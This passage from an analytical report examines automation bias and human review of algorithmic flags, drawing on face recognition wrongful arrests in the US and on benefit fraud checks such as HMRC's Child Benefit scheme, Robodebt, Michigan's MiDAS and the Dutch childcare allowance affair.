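This agency had advantages that many others lack. About five people discussed each case, they had information the algorithm lacked, and nobody had to justify ignoring the score. Still, other studies also suggest that experts are less prone to automation bias on tasks from their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the few such studies that did find bias had much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others had paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 specialists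 diagnosed growths from colonoscopy videos. They followed the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and did better with its help than they or the AI did alone.

Expertise is not a complete defence, however. Fingerprint examiners use software that ranks possible matches from a database. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dror and colleagues secretly shuffled the ranking. Working examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

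Evidence about the police comes mostly from observation and case records. In 2019, the first independent review of live face recognition trials in London found a "presumption to intervene", according to Computer Weekly. Officers tended to stop the people the system flagged, even when the match was wrong. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* reports that journalists obtained detailed records from 23 US police departments, 15 of which had arrested people on AI matches without any independent evidence. Those records cover searches that ended in arrest, so they show that some officers skipped the check, but not how many bad matches other officers caught and dropped. We would need that number to estimate c.

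### Ignoring good advice and choosing what to believe

People also reject good advice from algorithms, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In the aircraft test, both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds analysed, much more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may simply have felt sure of their first answer. Although the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, they were no more willing to accept correct advice.

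People may be more reluctant to follow an AI's judgment when it is an accusation. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to spot lies with help from an AI that was right about 90% of the time. They tended to reject its confident accusations, and were right only 76% of the time. This reluctance would protect innocent people but also clear some guilty ones. Officials whose job is to find fraud might not share it.

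The same person can show both aversion and overtrust, and may accept a machine's output when it fits an existing belief and dismiss it otherwise. Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 members of the public two simulated face searches, each with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one search, each face came with a random confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. People thought the face with the highest score looked most like the culprit, but they were no more likely to pick it. In the other search, each face came with a random biographical detail. Among people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with a supposed record of similar crimes, against 22.6% for the man with a supposed military past. The faces in the first search were white and those in the second were Black, so race may account for some of the difference. But if detectives behave the same way, c is lowest for people with a criminal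 record, whom the police already readily suspect.

### How agencies make it worse

Managers decide how much time officials have. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on automation when they had less time, and armies and welfare offices often buy software to work faster. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an American army corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. Much of the old unit's work was presumably gathering information rather than checking it, but 20 people still have far fewer chances to notice a mistake.

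Better software should give officials more time to check each flag. In the earlier example, the plainly bad system flags about 10,900 people, guilty and innocent, and the mediocre one about 1,900, so the same staff could give each flag nearly six times as much attention. The gain disappears if managers cut staff to match or use the spare hours to screen more people. A quota of closed cases has a similar effect, because accepting the flag is usually the quickest way to close a case.

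Officials may also fear blame. A caseworker who overrides a flag can be blamed if the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, but if she accepts a false flag, she can say that the system got it wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same, and going along with a default can feel like inaction. Fear of blame is a plausible explanation, but none of these experiments measured what officials expected to happen to them if they overrode a machine. In some agencies, staff may simply not think they have the authority to override the system, like the Idaho officials who reviewed disability appeals.

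Claims about a product can raise trust in it even when the product hasn't changed. In the aircraft test, Kahn and colleagues told participants either that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases after the first description and 4.6% after the second. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so its accuracy didn't depend on the description. They treat the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, which it would be if the description were true. But a salesman's assurance could have the same effect, even on the cadets, who were the best at resisting bad advice.

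Scores create a similar problem. A similarity score of 0.98 from a face recognition system does not mean there is a 98% chance that two photos show the same person, because that chance also depends on how many faces the system searched and whether the culprit is among them. In British police trials, officers were more likely to assume that an alert was correct when its score was higher, according to Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials*. Few users have learned to interpret the results. Stewart and Kukucka cite an official American report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

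### Does checking fall faster than error?

Even if people become less careful with better software, more false flags will go uncaught only if the share that people miss grows by a larger factor than the false positive rate shrinks.

An older review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A system whose accuracy varies is both less accurate and less predictable, and the unpredictability may be what keeps people alert. The finding therefore does not by itself show that accuracy breeds complacency, although it is often taken to mean that.

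The strongest support for the trust version comes from a study of recruiters doing their usual work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. But this effect evidently doesn't appear everywhere. In the lie-detection experiment, people who used the better AI were right 76% of the time, while people who used a much weaker model were right 57% of the time.

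*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers that fit the model more directly. It asked 801 untrained people whether pairs of similar-looking strangers, whom commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched, showed the same person. Reviewers missed 8.5% of the false matches made at the software's loosest settings. They missed 21% at settings about a hundred times stricter, because the few strangers who still matched looked very much alike. The miss rate rose only by a factor of about 2.5, so if these rates held in practice, the stricter settings would reduce the number of false matches that got past both the software and the reviewer about fortyfold.

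The experiment measured how hard the errors were to spot but not the effect of complacency, because the reviewers did not see the software's verdict. Complacency could not have reversed the result, though. Even if reviewers at the strictest setting had approved every false match, the share they missed would have risen about twelvefold, while the number of errors fell a hundredfold. But complacency could cancel a smaller improvement. If a new version of the software only halved the number of false matches, reviewers who had missed 8.5% would cancel the benefit by missing 17%, which could easily happen if they relaxed a little.

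The assumption that officials' checking falls faster than the error rate is therefore plausible for small gains in accuracy but doubtful for large ones. It is most plausible when a system's reputation improves more than the system does, as could happen after a confident sales pitch or a good result on an unrepresentative test.

These experiments were also too short to show much of the complacency Bainbridge described. Most of the face reviewers finished within ten minutes, and the cadets took a median of 12. A proper test would last for weeks and have working fraud investigators or police reviewers judge old cases with known outcomes, so that no one was harmed. The researchers would randomly assign each official to software whose flags were right 8%, 47% or 90% of the time, as in the table, and would tell half of each group that the software was more accurate than it was. Even with the best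 system, twenty officials reviewing 50 flags a day would see about 500 false ones in a five-day week, enough to estimate c. Since the mediocre system has a tenth of the bad system's false positive rate, the trust version would pass only if officials using the mediocre system let through more than ten times as large a share of false flags as those using the bad one.

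## How do face recognition errors lead to wrongful arrests?

Lawsuits in the United States have begun to describe each decision police made between a false face recognition match and an arrest. Unlike most of the experiments, they involve officers working on real cases, but most of the detail comes from the people suing.

### How a search works

Police start with a "probe image" of someone they can't identify, such as a still from a shop camera. The software converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features, and compares it with the template of every photo in a database. Each comparison gets a similarity score, and the people with the highest scores become candidates. This description comes from the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon, the Florida man whose alibi police weighed against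 a face match.

If a template had only two numbers, each face would be a point on a map, and the software would look for the points closest to the probe image's point. Real templates are much longer, but the principle is the same, and some point is always the closest. If the culprit isn't in the database, someone else will rank first, unless the operator has set a similarity threshold that no one in the database meets.

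A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains more people who look like him. Florida's system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million mugshots and driver's licence photos in 2022, and at least 196 law enforcement agencies could use it. In a database that size, the stranger who matches best may look very much like the person on camera.

### What a "93% match" means

In Dillon's case, a sergeant reported "a 93% match on facial features". The figure measured how similar two face templates were, not how likely they were to come from the same person. A similarity score is easier to misread as a probability when it is written as a percentage. Some products score from zero to 1,000 instead, and few people would mistake a score of 930 for a probability.

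To estimate the chance that the top candidate is the culprit, police would also need to know how often the culprit is in the database. Suppose the software ranks him first in 90% of the searches where he is there. If he is there in half of all searches, the top candidate is the culprit 45% of the time. If he is there in only one search in five, this falls to 18%. The top scores might be similar in both cases, because a large database can contain a close lookalike when the culprit is missing.

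The rest of the candidate list would help a detective judge how much weight to give the top score. A list can contain dozens of people, at most one of whom is the culprit, and he may rank far below the top. A score of 93 is weaker evidence if ten other people scored 92. According to the complaint, the sergeant passed on Dillon's name and score without saying how many other candidates there were or how they had scored.

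### How a lookalike contaminates a lineup

Detectives often show a candidate's photo to a witness alongside photos of people they know to be innocent, called fillers. This is a reasonable test if detectives found the suspect through something other than his face, such as an attempt to sell the stolen goods. An innocent suspect found this way is no more likely than the fillers to look like the culprit, so a witness who picks him out adds new evidence.

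After a face recognition search, the suspect is in the lineup because he looks like the culprit. Police choose fillers, the other people in the lineup, who resemble the suspect, so the fillers will usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. If the suspect is innocent, a witness who remembers the culprit fairly well may therefore choose him.

A witness's identification can be much weaker evidence when face recognition has selected a suspect who looks like the culprit. Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. Being picked out then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If witnesses pick out an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The detective hears the same confident answer in both cases and may think that a second, independent source has confirmed the match. Using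 one AI system to check another has the same problem when both make the same mistakes.

According to the complaint, a witness wrongly chose the lookalike in more than half of the 15 American wrongful arrests publicly known by June 2026. In some others, the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of the photos, which has a similar weakness. Yu and Wessler, who work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list differences between suspects and the people arrested that should have made officers hesitate. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her over a carjacking.

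### Robert Dillon

This account comes from the allegations in Dillon's complaint, not from court findings. On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day, an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The face recognition search apparently used those photos or others no better. Asking for the video file would have been an easy first check, but the sergeant who ran the search apparently did not assess the quality of the images at all.

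The restaurant's manager told the investigating officer that the man was a regular customer, so footage from his earlier visits might have shown his face more clearly. He also seems to have ordered online or through an app, which could have left a phone number or payment details. The complaint says police looked for neither the footage nor the order records, although either might have led them to the right man without face recognition.

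The match arrived on 15 December, and the officer called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. He said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. By Dillon's account, the officer replied that he was convinced Dillon was the suspect. The officer could have looked for the scar in the footage, or considered whether someone who lived five hours away was likely to be a regular at that restaurant.

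In January the officer did make one independent check, requesting records from licence plate cameras. They had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after. That is weak evidence by itself, since a man can travel in someone else's car, but it fitted everything Dillon had said. Two days before that result came back, another officer had shown six photos to the manager, but nobody showed them to the girl. The manager had been busy on the night and had not followed the man's conversation with the girl, but she said she was 100% sure that the man was Dillon.

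The case then sat untouched for six months. When the officer applied for a warrant on 31 July 2024, he included the 93% match and the manager's choice but left out Dillon's denial, the distance, the plate search and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Police arrested Dillon on 26 August and held him overnight, and he had to pledge the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

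The police department already had a rule that officers must treat face recognition results strictly as investigative leads and make their own determination of identity. But the rule did not specify what evidence they needed, so an officer could believe that a lineup was enough. After the arrest, the department said that the decision to seek a warrant belonged to the state attorney's office. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose staff had run the search, said he would probably throw out anyone who offered him a match as grounds for an arrest.

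A better system might have given Dillon a lower score, or ranked the real culprit first if his photo was in the database. But the officer already had good reasons to doubt the match, and a more accurate system would have given him even less incentive to act on them.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, used face recognition software to search for the face on a fake identity card, and the search led police to Angela Lipps. The West Fargo department uses Clearview AI, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026), and its chief said the software had identified a potential suspect with "similar features" to Lipps.

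Early reports said, and Fargo's detectives believed, that police had searched images from the banks' cameras. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the police chief discovered only in March 2026, eight months after the arrest, that the image was the photo on a fake card. He pointed out that such a photo need not show the person using the card. Someone may have copied a picture of Lipps onto it. If so, the software identified her face correctly, and even perfect face recognition would not have stopped the detectives from wrongly concluding that she had used the card.

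If Fargo police had called West Fargo to ask which picture its officers had searched, they would have discovered the misunderstanding. Instead, a Fargo detective compared the bank footage with Lipps's driver's licence and social media photos and decided that her face, hair and build matched. Lipps says they did not, and ABC News reports that her complaint also mentions different tattoos. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. Police also had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA, according to Wessler in an A&E article, and could have sought a warrant for Lipps's phone location records.

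West Fargo police had the same lead as Fargo police but told MPR News that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Fargo police sought a warrant for Lipps. Her lawsuit alleges that the detective did not disclose that the match came from the fake card, or that such matches are only leads, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The lawsuit also says the department had no policy or training on face recognition at the time. The chief has said that the warrant rested on more than the match and that prosecutors and a judge found probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, according to O'Neal's *Grandmother Held Without Bail After AI Software Error*.

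Lipps spent 163 days in jail, slightly less than the six months many reports give and consistent with MPR News' figure of more than five months. US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. The 163 days run from her arrest to 24 December, when the case ended.

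The match was only part of the reason Lipps was held for so long. Some of the delay involved alleged probation violations in Tennessee, and O'Neal says Lipps also contested her transfer to North Dakota. She could not pay the $100,000 bond there. Fargo police say they did not know until early December that she was in custody. When they met her and her lawyer on 19 December, her bank records, which someone could have requested before the arrest, showed her buying cigarettes and depositing Social Security cheques in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The case ended five days later.

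### What the judge gets to see

A judge who must approve a warrant may not catch a bad face recognition match, because the judge mostly knows what the detective writes down. Randal Reid, a Georgia man, spent six days in jail in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The detective had found him with Clearview but told the judge only that "a credible source" had identified him. Police had obtained warrants for two other people over the same theft, and those applications also cited a credible source. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the sheriff's office later paid Reid $200,000 without admitting fault.

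Detectives sometimes don't know where a lead came from. After a series of bank frauds in Maryland, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her, without saying who had done the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case. According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives did little more than compare the photos themselves, and Williams spent six months in jail.

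In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that a detective could be sued for jailing Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. The case began in August 2024, when a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that face recognition software returned an old booking photo of Osorio and the Facebook profile of a different man, so at least one result was wrong. The detective settled on Osorio, even though his department's policy treated matches only as leads. The lawsuit does not explain why he chose Osorio.

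According to ID Tech, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that police cannot arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI match, and he refused qualified immunity for now. He also saw "good reason" to think that the detective would not have got his warrant if he had fully explained how he chose Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the case continue.

Other courts may not go as far. In 2025 a federal judge called Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer who prepared the warrant, according to Insurance Journal (2025). One difference is that a witness had picked Woodruff out of a photo lineup, whereas the case against Osorio apparently had nothing beyond the match. If courts accept that kind of lineup as corroboration, the Kentucky principle may do little for people like Dillon. More than half of the known cases involved such a lineup.

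### How accurate is the software now?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the American government's face recognition tests, reports its visa and border results at a false match rate of one in a million per comparison. At that rate, a search of Florida's 38.5 million photos would produce nearly 40 false matches on average, even if the submitted image were as clear as a visa photo.

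The images police try to identify are often much worse than mugshots and licence photos, which show people facing the camera in good light. A police image may show half a face in shadow. Florida's training materials acknowledge that poor images reduce performance but, according to Dillon's complaint, set no numerical minimum for image quality.

Cuellar and colleagues found that blur mostly causes misses, which is less reassuring when police use a ranked list without a strict threshold. If blur pushes the culprit down the list, an innocent person takes his place at the top and becomes a false lead for the detective.

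Some groups face a higher risk than others. The British laboratory test found a more than hundredfold gap between Black and white people, but it covered one country's police software and the result may not hold elsewhere. For Florida's system, Dillon's complaint cites a 2012 study that found lower accuracy for people of colour, women and adults under 30, but the software has probably changed a lot since then.

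Yu and Wessler say that most of the known wrongful arrests were of Black people. The software's errors may be part of the reason, but so may police choices about whose faces to store and whom to search for. The list of known arrests also includes white people, and it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

### How common are these arrests?

ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists 15 known cases as of June 2026, a small number for a country as large as the United States. They include that of Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail because of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had also run the search in Dillon's case. Payne links the same office to the arrest of a 38-year-old father she calls Nick. Osorio is not on the ACLU's list, so the total had reached at least 16 by November.

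The true number is almost certainly higher. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. Others may never find out that a face search led to their arrest, because a warrant can leave it out, as Reid's did. Even defendants who know about the search may be unable to investigate it. Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, said that FACES had matched him falsely, but the courts denied him the records he needed to challenge the system. His case isn't among the 15, and it's hard to tell whether it should be.

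Known wrongful arrests are a tiny fraction of face recognition searches, partly because most searches presumably don't lead to an arrest. It is more useful to know how many of the arrests that follow a match are wrong. Florida's FACES system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year. If 1% of those searches led to an arrest and 1% of those arrests were wrong, the state would have nearly ten wrongful arrests a year. If 10% of the arrests were wrong, it would have nearly a hundred. Nobody has published the numbers needed to choose between these possibilities. In North Dakota, nobody tracks how often police use AI in criminal cases at all, according to a state legal-aid commission quoted in flyingpenguin's *Clear View of Police Using AI to Jail an Innocent Woman*.

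Police in Western Australia reportedly scanned 1.38 million faces in a live trial and got nine wrong alerts. That would be about one per 153,000 faces, compared with one per 74 in Cardiff in 2017. If the figures are right, a well-run live system can make very few mistakes. This is weaker evidence about the American cases, because live cameras normally check faces against a limited list of wanted people rather than tens of millions of photos. Judging how far officers should trust an alert would also require the number of correct alerts, because nine wrong alerts out of 900 would be a much smaller problem than nine out of 12.

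Face recognition also has to be compared with what police would do without it. Mistaken eyewitnesses were sending innocent people to prison long before this software existed, and anonymous tips can be malicious as well as wrong. Replacing a poor witness with a good search might reduce wrongful arrests. In many of the known cases, though, police turned to a witness after the search, and the witness repeated its mistake.

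Nobody can say whether arrests that start with a face match are more likely to be wrong than those that start with a witness or a tip without a count of searches, arrests and outcomes. The rise in known cases, from at least eight in January 2025 to 15 in June 2026, doesn't show that police have become more careless, because searches and press attention may also have grown. The known cases also can't test the trust version of the claim, because a false match that a detective investigated and dropped is unlikely to end in a lawsuit.

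## How do fraud checks on benefits accuse innocent people?

Unlike police forces, benefits agencies often have figures on how many people they flagged and how many of those turned out to have done nothing wrong. Some of the fullest recent figures concern HMRC's Child Benefit checks, which the National Audit Office examined in June 2026.

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad without reporting it may keep receiving money for years. HMRC first estimated that such families cost it between £10 million and £30 million a year. It compared its claims with travel data from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to find them.

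### Matching claims to flights

Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving the country. The Home Office's records come mainly from details that carriers submit before a journey, so they show who planned to travel. A mother who cancelled her flight because a child fell ill could look like someone who had emigrated. A father who flew to France and came home by ferry could too, because HMRC at first used only flight data. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data could start an enquiry but could not settle where someone lived.

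The law that allowed the two departments to share data required a pilot. In 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as a government posting overseas. Experienced staff then looked up the rest in payroll records and removed 527 who evidently still had jobs in Britain. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the country. It decided that 2,245 (61%) were ineligible.

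Because the pilot's sample was random, the base-rate calculation can be repeated with real figures. About 1.1% of the claimants were ineligible and caught, while the travel data wrongly flagged 1,938 of the other 197,755, or about 1%. The invented fraud case had the same false positive rate, but its base rate was about eleven times lower, so only 8% of its flags were right. If HMRC's verdicts were correct, 54% of the pilot's flags were right before anyone was asked for evidence. Some verdicts may have been wrong, because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply.

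HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that the full scheme would return about £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects a return of at least £3 for every £1.

### Why HMRC dropped the payroll check

HMRC had planned to run the full scheme with experienced compliance staff from tax credits, an older benefit that was closing, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check takes some judgement, since a company director can live abroad and still be on a British payroll, and HMRC thought it too complicated for the temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, the people working on the scheme decided to move the check to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk. HMRC's head later said the department had "streamlined"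 the process, and the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee called the rollout "cavalier", according to Dunton (2025), in *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*.

The period covered by the travel data also changed by accident, from the previous 12 months to the previous five years. HMRC didn't notice at first because the share of claimants matched had stayed about the same. The longer period made it more likely that a parent would come under suspicion for an absence that had ended before the child was born.

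HMRC stopped payments before asking for an explanation because it did so in similar small checks, and because benefit law gave it discretion to act when someone's eligibility appeared to be in question. In the pilot, 61% of the people who lost their payments were ineligible, which HMRC treated as confirmation that its approach was right. But nearly four in ten were eligible. HMRC had predicted in its own assessment that people like them would face only a "small additional administrational burden".

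Claimants had to find evidence such as return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor, normally within a month. Someone who had cancelled a trip had no return ticket to send. Anyone whose trip was to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had never tested. HMRC believes most of the claimants got this version.

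Between August and October 2025, HMRC stopped payments on 23,794 Child Benefit claims. About 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of a local airport and return through Dublin, crossing the land border without leaving a travel record. The pilot's sample of 200,000 had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, an HMRC official told MPs (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). Even a large pilot can easily miss a fault that affects a small group.

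Around the middle of October, HMRC realised something was wrong because so many claimants were phoning. Complaints about Child Benefit had not risen, so they would not have revealed the problem. HMRC still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and stopped opening them at the end of the month. It told the National Audit Office that a member of staff had made each decision to suspend payments, with no automated decision-making. But the staff were new and were instructed to suspend payments first, so their involvement did little for eligible parents.

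### Why 59% and 71% are both right

By April 2026, HMRC had cleared 14,156 of the 23,794 claims, or 59%. It had confirmed 8,829 claimants as eligible through its enquiries and restored payments to another 5,327 after belatedly checking payroll records. It had found 9,010 claims ineligible and was still considering the remaining 3%. The National Audit Office's figure of more than 8,000 eligible claimants apparently leaves out those cleared through payroll records.

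In January 2026, HMRC told MPs that 17,048 payments, or 71%, had resumed by the end of December. Resuming a payment didn't mean that HMRC had found the claimant eligible, and the two totals imply that about 2,900 claims with resumed payments were not among those cleared in April. HMRC may have ruled some of them ineligible later, but neither set of figures shows what happened to them.

By the end of December, HMRC had found only 1,109 claimants ineligible. About 5,600 cases were still open because, as Dunton reports, the claimants had not responded and HMRC assumed they had left the country. Many probably had, but some letters may have gone to old addresses, and some parents may have given up on the form. If even a tenth of those who didn't respond were eligible, 560 families lost a benefit they were due, and HMRC would presumably count the money it stopped paying them as a saving.

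The 59% could also be too high. After the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and its new payroll check was less thorough than the one in the pilot. The National Audit Office thinks the phone calls probably lowered the standard of evidence. So the fall in the share found ineligible, from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout, doesn't prove that the travel data became less accurate.

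By a rough estimate, HMRC would have spared 5,327 people, or 38% of those it later cleared, if it had run its simplified payroll check first. The other 8,829 would still have lost their payments, perhaps because many were self-employed or not working and had no payslips for HMRC to find. Asking people before suspending their payments could have protected people in both groups, which suggests that suspending first did more harm than skipping the payroll check.

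HMRC expanded a method after an encouraging pilot and removed one of the checks that had produced the result. This is weaker evidence for the trust version of the claim than it first appears. HMRC dropped the check because it lacked experienced staff, and it might have done so even if the pilot had been less impressive.

### What HMRC saved and what it changed

HMRC saved £60 million in the first rollout, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It had forecast savings of £366 million over five years, but later told Parliament that it expected the total to be lower.

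The return of £14 for every £1 is the value of fraud and error prevented divided by what the state spends on preventing it. This figure leaves out the hours parents spend collecting bank statements and the interest on money they borrow while payments are suspended. Compensation would reduce the return, but by April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of only £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each on average.

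When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments, and another month before making a final decision. Staff checked payroll records first. The travel data now included ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and absences from before a child's birth. Parents had to supply two kinds of evidence instead of four. HMRC began with 50 new cases a week and raised this to 100 in April. It has since moved the scheme into normal operation. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a parliamentary inquiry into how departments should manage the risks of such experiments.

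### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a simple arithmetic mistake when checking whether people had under-reported their earnings. The government paid unemployment and similar benefits each fortnight, based on what a person had earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's totals covered a whole year. The scheme divided each person's annual total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what they had declared.

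In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. A claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The state pays her 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, and she is entitled to all of it.

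Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. The averaging method therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

Averaging annual income gives the right answer for someone who claims all year and earns between A$100 and A$1,100 every fortnight, because each extra dollar cuts the benefit by 50 cents whichever fortnight it is earned in. The method goes wrong when earnings move outside that range or when someone claims for only part of the year. It was therefore worst for people with seasonal or casual work, who are common among those who need unemployment benefits. A test on people with steady jobs could have made the method look accurate.

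Before Robodebt, officials asked employers for missing income details. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to current and former claimants and expected them to explain the discrepancy in their income records, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the records, the department could use their average income instead. An average didn't show what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not establish a debt. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) found that lawyers inside the government had warned in 2014 that the method might not be lawful.

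In 2021, the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Some may have been overpaid, but the refunds didn't depend on recalculating each person's entitlement, so the number who owed nothing is unknown. A settlement that year included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

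### Michigan turned a mismatch into fraud

MIDAS, the system that wrongly flagged Brian Russell in Michigan, also compared what people claiming unemployment benefits had reported with what their employers had reported, and treated a discrepancy as possible fraud. But fraud requires intent, and a discrepancy can't show whether the claimant lied or misunderstood a question, or whether the employer made a typing error.

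The system tried to fill this gap with an online questionnaire asking, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. Claimants normally had ten days to answer. Many had stopped claiming benefits and no longer looked at the account where the questions appeared. If a claimant didn't reply, MIDAS could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. Michigan law then allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a disputed US$1,000 could become a bill for US$5,000 before interest. The state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

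The error rates of MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, are among the worst on record for any such system. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that the state's own review found 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings to be wrong. Officials had some involvement in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong, bringing the total to about 44,000 false findings of fraud. Raji and colleagues' figure of more than 20,000 comes from an earlier review of fewer cases.

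The error rate was about half as high when officials were involved, but this may be because they handled different kinds of cases. They still approved thousands of false accusations. The state refunded about US$21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another US$20 million to settle a lawsuit.

### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, it chose which applications to check using a risk model that learned from past cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one indicator. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of the scores, and so might not have been able to tell a parent what was wrong.

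The model selected only some of the parents caught up in the affair. In some of the best-known cases, investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the allowance for all its customers, without using any risk score. Parents then had to prove that they had arranged the childcare properly and paid their own share of the cost. If they couldn't prove every part of this, the authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back.

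Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the allowance covers €10,000 and the parents must pay €2,000. They can prove they paid only €1,800. A proportional rule would take back about €167, the share of the allowance that corresponds to the missing €200. The all-or-nothing rule takes back the full €10,000, 60 times as much.

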